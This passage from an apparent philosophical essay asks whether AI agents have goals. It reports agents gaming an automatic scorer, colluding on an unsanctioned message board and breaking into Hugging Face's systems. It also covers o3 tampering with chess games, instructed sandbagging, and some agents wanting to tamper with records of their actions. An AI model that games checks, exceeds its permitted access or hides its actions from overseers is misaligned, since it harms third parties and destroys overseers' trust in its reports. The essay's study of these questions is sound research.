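Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming relies too heavily on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, doesn't define in advance what would count as evidence, and uses words such as "pretending" too freely. In one study, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. The model did so, and they presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities. The result shows equally well that models follow instructions. Another study counted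 unexpected chess moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although they might only have been bad moves. (Summerfield and colleagues accept its main finding about o3, which tried to tamper with the game in 74% of matches.)

Some researchers suggest describing the shutdown problem in a less threatening way. Suppose we tell a model to recommend one dessert and then let it learn that another is better. If it sometimes recommends one and sometimes the other, it won't seem dangerous, but it is wavering between two instructions just as it might between finishing a task and shutting down. The role-play reading needs a mundane case like this as a control. If models wavered as much over desserts, the shutdown story would have little effect on their behaviour. Wavering isn't evidence that a model lacks goals, though, since people also waver when they have promised to be in two places.

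The comparison with an actor has a weakness that Summerfield and colleagues partly acknowledge. We can observe what an actor wants when he has no script. A language model always responds to some text, and they note that it has no single character of its own to return to. It may be more useful to ask how many different prompts lead a model to pursue the same aim. If a model tried to avoid being shut down in office emails, recipes and spy stories alike, however researchers worded them, saying it was playing a part would explain very little.

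### Whether a language model can intend anything

Some philosophers reject the starting point of this discussion because they think language models can't intend anything by what they write. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) begin with an example in which Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her intention determines whether "bat" refers to an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that all words need such intentions, because marks and sounds have no meaning by themselves. If a language model has no such intentions, its outputs mean nothing, however useful they are to readers.

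They don't require Sita to think about her intentions. It is enough that a thought containing the concept of the animal explains why she says the sentence. They give several reasons for denying that anything similar happens in a language model:

- The software first breaks text into pieces chosen for efficient processing, and these often don't match units of meaning.
- It gives "bat" the same number whichever kind of bat the writer meant.
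- Networks of the same type can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing tells the network that its numbers stand for words.
- Training rewards the prediction of the next piece of text, so if the model intends anything, it intends to predict.
- The choice of each piece is partly random, and the same question can get incompatible answers.

The point about "bat" is true only of the network's input, because later layers combine each word with the words around it. The activity for "bat" can therefore differ between a passage about cricket and one about caves. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the rhyme that Claude was preparing, the rest of the line changed to suit it, so an internal state can explain what a model writes in something like the way a thought explains what Sita says. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that such a state stands for the word "rabbit" and not for rabbits. That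 question is harder, and the rhyme experiment doesn't settle it.

The argument from training infers a model's goals from the training that shaped it. That inference fails for the agent that was trained to get coins but ran past them, and it is no more reliable for language-model agents.

A model could have goals even if its outputs were meaningless. A rat means nothing by pressing a lever, but it can press the lever because it wants sugar. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is a reason not to take "I don't want to be shut down" as testimony, but it doesn't rule out goals as an explanation of what an agent does with its tools.

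Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider whether a model's words could have meaning even if the model has no intentions. The model might pass on meaning that people put into the text, as a printing press does. Lederman and Mahowald defend this idea for much of what models write, including new sentences, but think it has trouble when a model uses a new name for a new thing. For example, a coding agent might find a fault nobody had noticed and call it "the Tuesday bug" from then on. No earlier writer used that name for that fault, so the model can't have inherited its meaning.

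The difficulty disappears if the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationists can easily accept that it does, since they hold that a system has such attitudes if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Interpretationism is a form of the view that goals are patterns in behaviour. On this view, very simple creatures can have attitudes, and a system needs neither consciousness nor intelligence to have them. This makes "the model wants to finish" easier to accept and also less remarkable.

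Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, starts from nearly the same theory but reaches a conclusion much closer to the sceptics' view. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac had married, and it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then correctly answered that Balzac wasn't in Rome on his wedding day, and that a devoted reader who wanted to see the town where he married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these replies only by assuming that the model had a belief about the wedding.

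Frankish is much less willing to attribute desires. Under the intentional stance, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People need to cooperate, so they want to inform and warn each other, but a language model has no needs that informing anyone would meet. Frankish therefore attributes to it one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. A player receives text and has to reply in a way that would be cooperative in a human conversation. On his account, ChatGPT only wants to make good moves in this game, just as a chess program only wants to play chess, and if it begged not to be switched off, that would be another move in the game.

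The appeal to needs seems out of place in a theory that justifies desires by their usefulness in prediction. A model doesn't need to play the chat game either, yet Frankish attributes that desire to it because doing so helps predict its replies. He also says we should credit people with more desires than this because their talk is connected to much of their other behaviour, and we can't make sense of it all by supposing that they are only chatting.

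Frankish was writing about chatbots, but tools let an agent do some things other than chat. When a coding agent reads an error message, changes a file and runs the tests again, we can predict its next step far better by assuming it wants the tests to pass than by assuming it wants to chat cooperatively. So by Frankish's standard, such an agent has at least one more desire than ChatGPT had.

### What moved the agents that attacked Hugging Face

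In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which it had unintentionally made impossible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the AI safety group Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days in total. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

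The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score on tasks they couldn't solve. Stealing the correct solutions was a lesser motive. The agents were also generally inclined to help their "peers", and they joined the attack although they recognised that it was out of scope and unethical. OpenAI had shared over a thousand transcripts, so the investigators could compare the agents' written reasoning with their messages and actions.

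The strongest evidence for the goal reading is that the agents acted on a false belief. They had found a way to produce the answers that the tasks asked for, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them, so they kept working for days on ways to deceive a check that didn't exist. They divided the work, tried several approaches, and moved to the attack in their hundreds when it looked promising. They then lost interest, partly because many runs had ended and partly because the attack had revealed nothing useful about the scorer. This pattern fits Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion, which tests whether behaviour follows a belief about means and fades when those means fail.

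The evidence doesn't suggest a survival instinct. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, and several crashed or ended their own runs while providing information to the others. This behaviour also counts somewhat against the idea that each agent cared only about its own score. The volunteers may have been giving up very little, since recruiters often approached agents with little budget left and told at least one that it had no score to lose. Still, an agent that wanted only to pass would have had no reason to help.

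Role play may better explain why the agents helped. Their messages were full of excitement at finding each other, and a newcomer to the board was in effect reading a script about a collective with a common cause. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, but at least one declined after judging the activity malicious.

Training may have contributed to this behaviour. Agents that earn reward by satisfying automatic checks could learn to persist and to look for weaknesses in those checks. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to establish whether particular reinforcement-learning runs strengthened such misbehaviour. An answer would explain where the tendency came from, but a learned tendency can still work through a represented goal, as it does when a rat has learned to press a lever for food it wants. A reader of one investigator's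 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence proposed the simpler explanation that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. This is the goal reading, but it does not account for the volunteers.

A model's written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of what produced its actions. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which a hint changed a model's answer but its reasoning didn't mention the hint. The reasoning of the agents studied here is more credible because it matched many actions that took a lot of effort. At least 20% of these agents wanted to tamper with the record of their actions, but they showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. So they probably weren't writing it for the scorer.

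Nobody has yet tested the motive by changing the agents' situation. Researchers could repeat the evaluation in a sealed simulation and truthfully tell some of the agents that the scorer checks only the final answer. Agents that wanted a passing score would then submit their answers and stop using the message board. If the informed agents kept investigating the scorer, a trained habit or playing a part in a shared story would explain their behaviour better.
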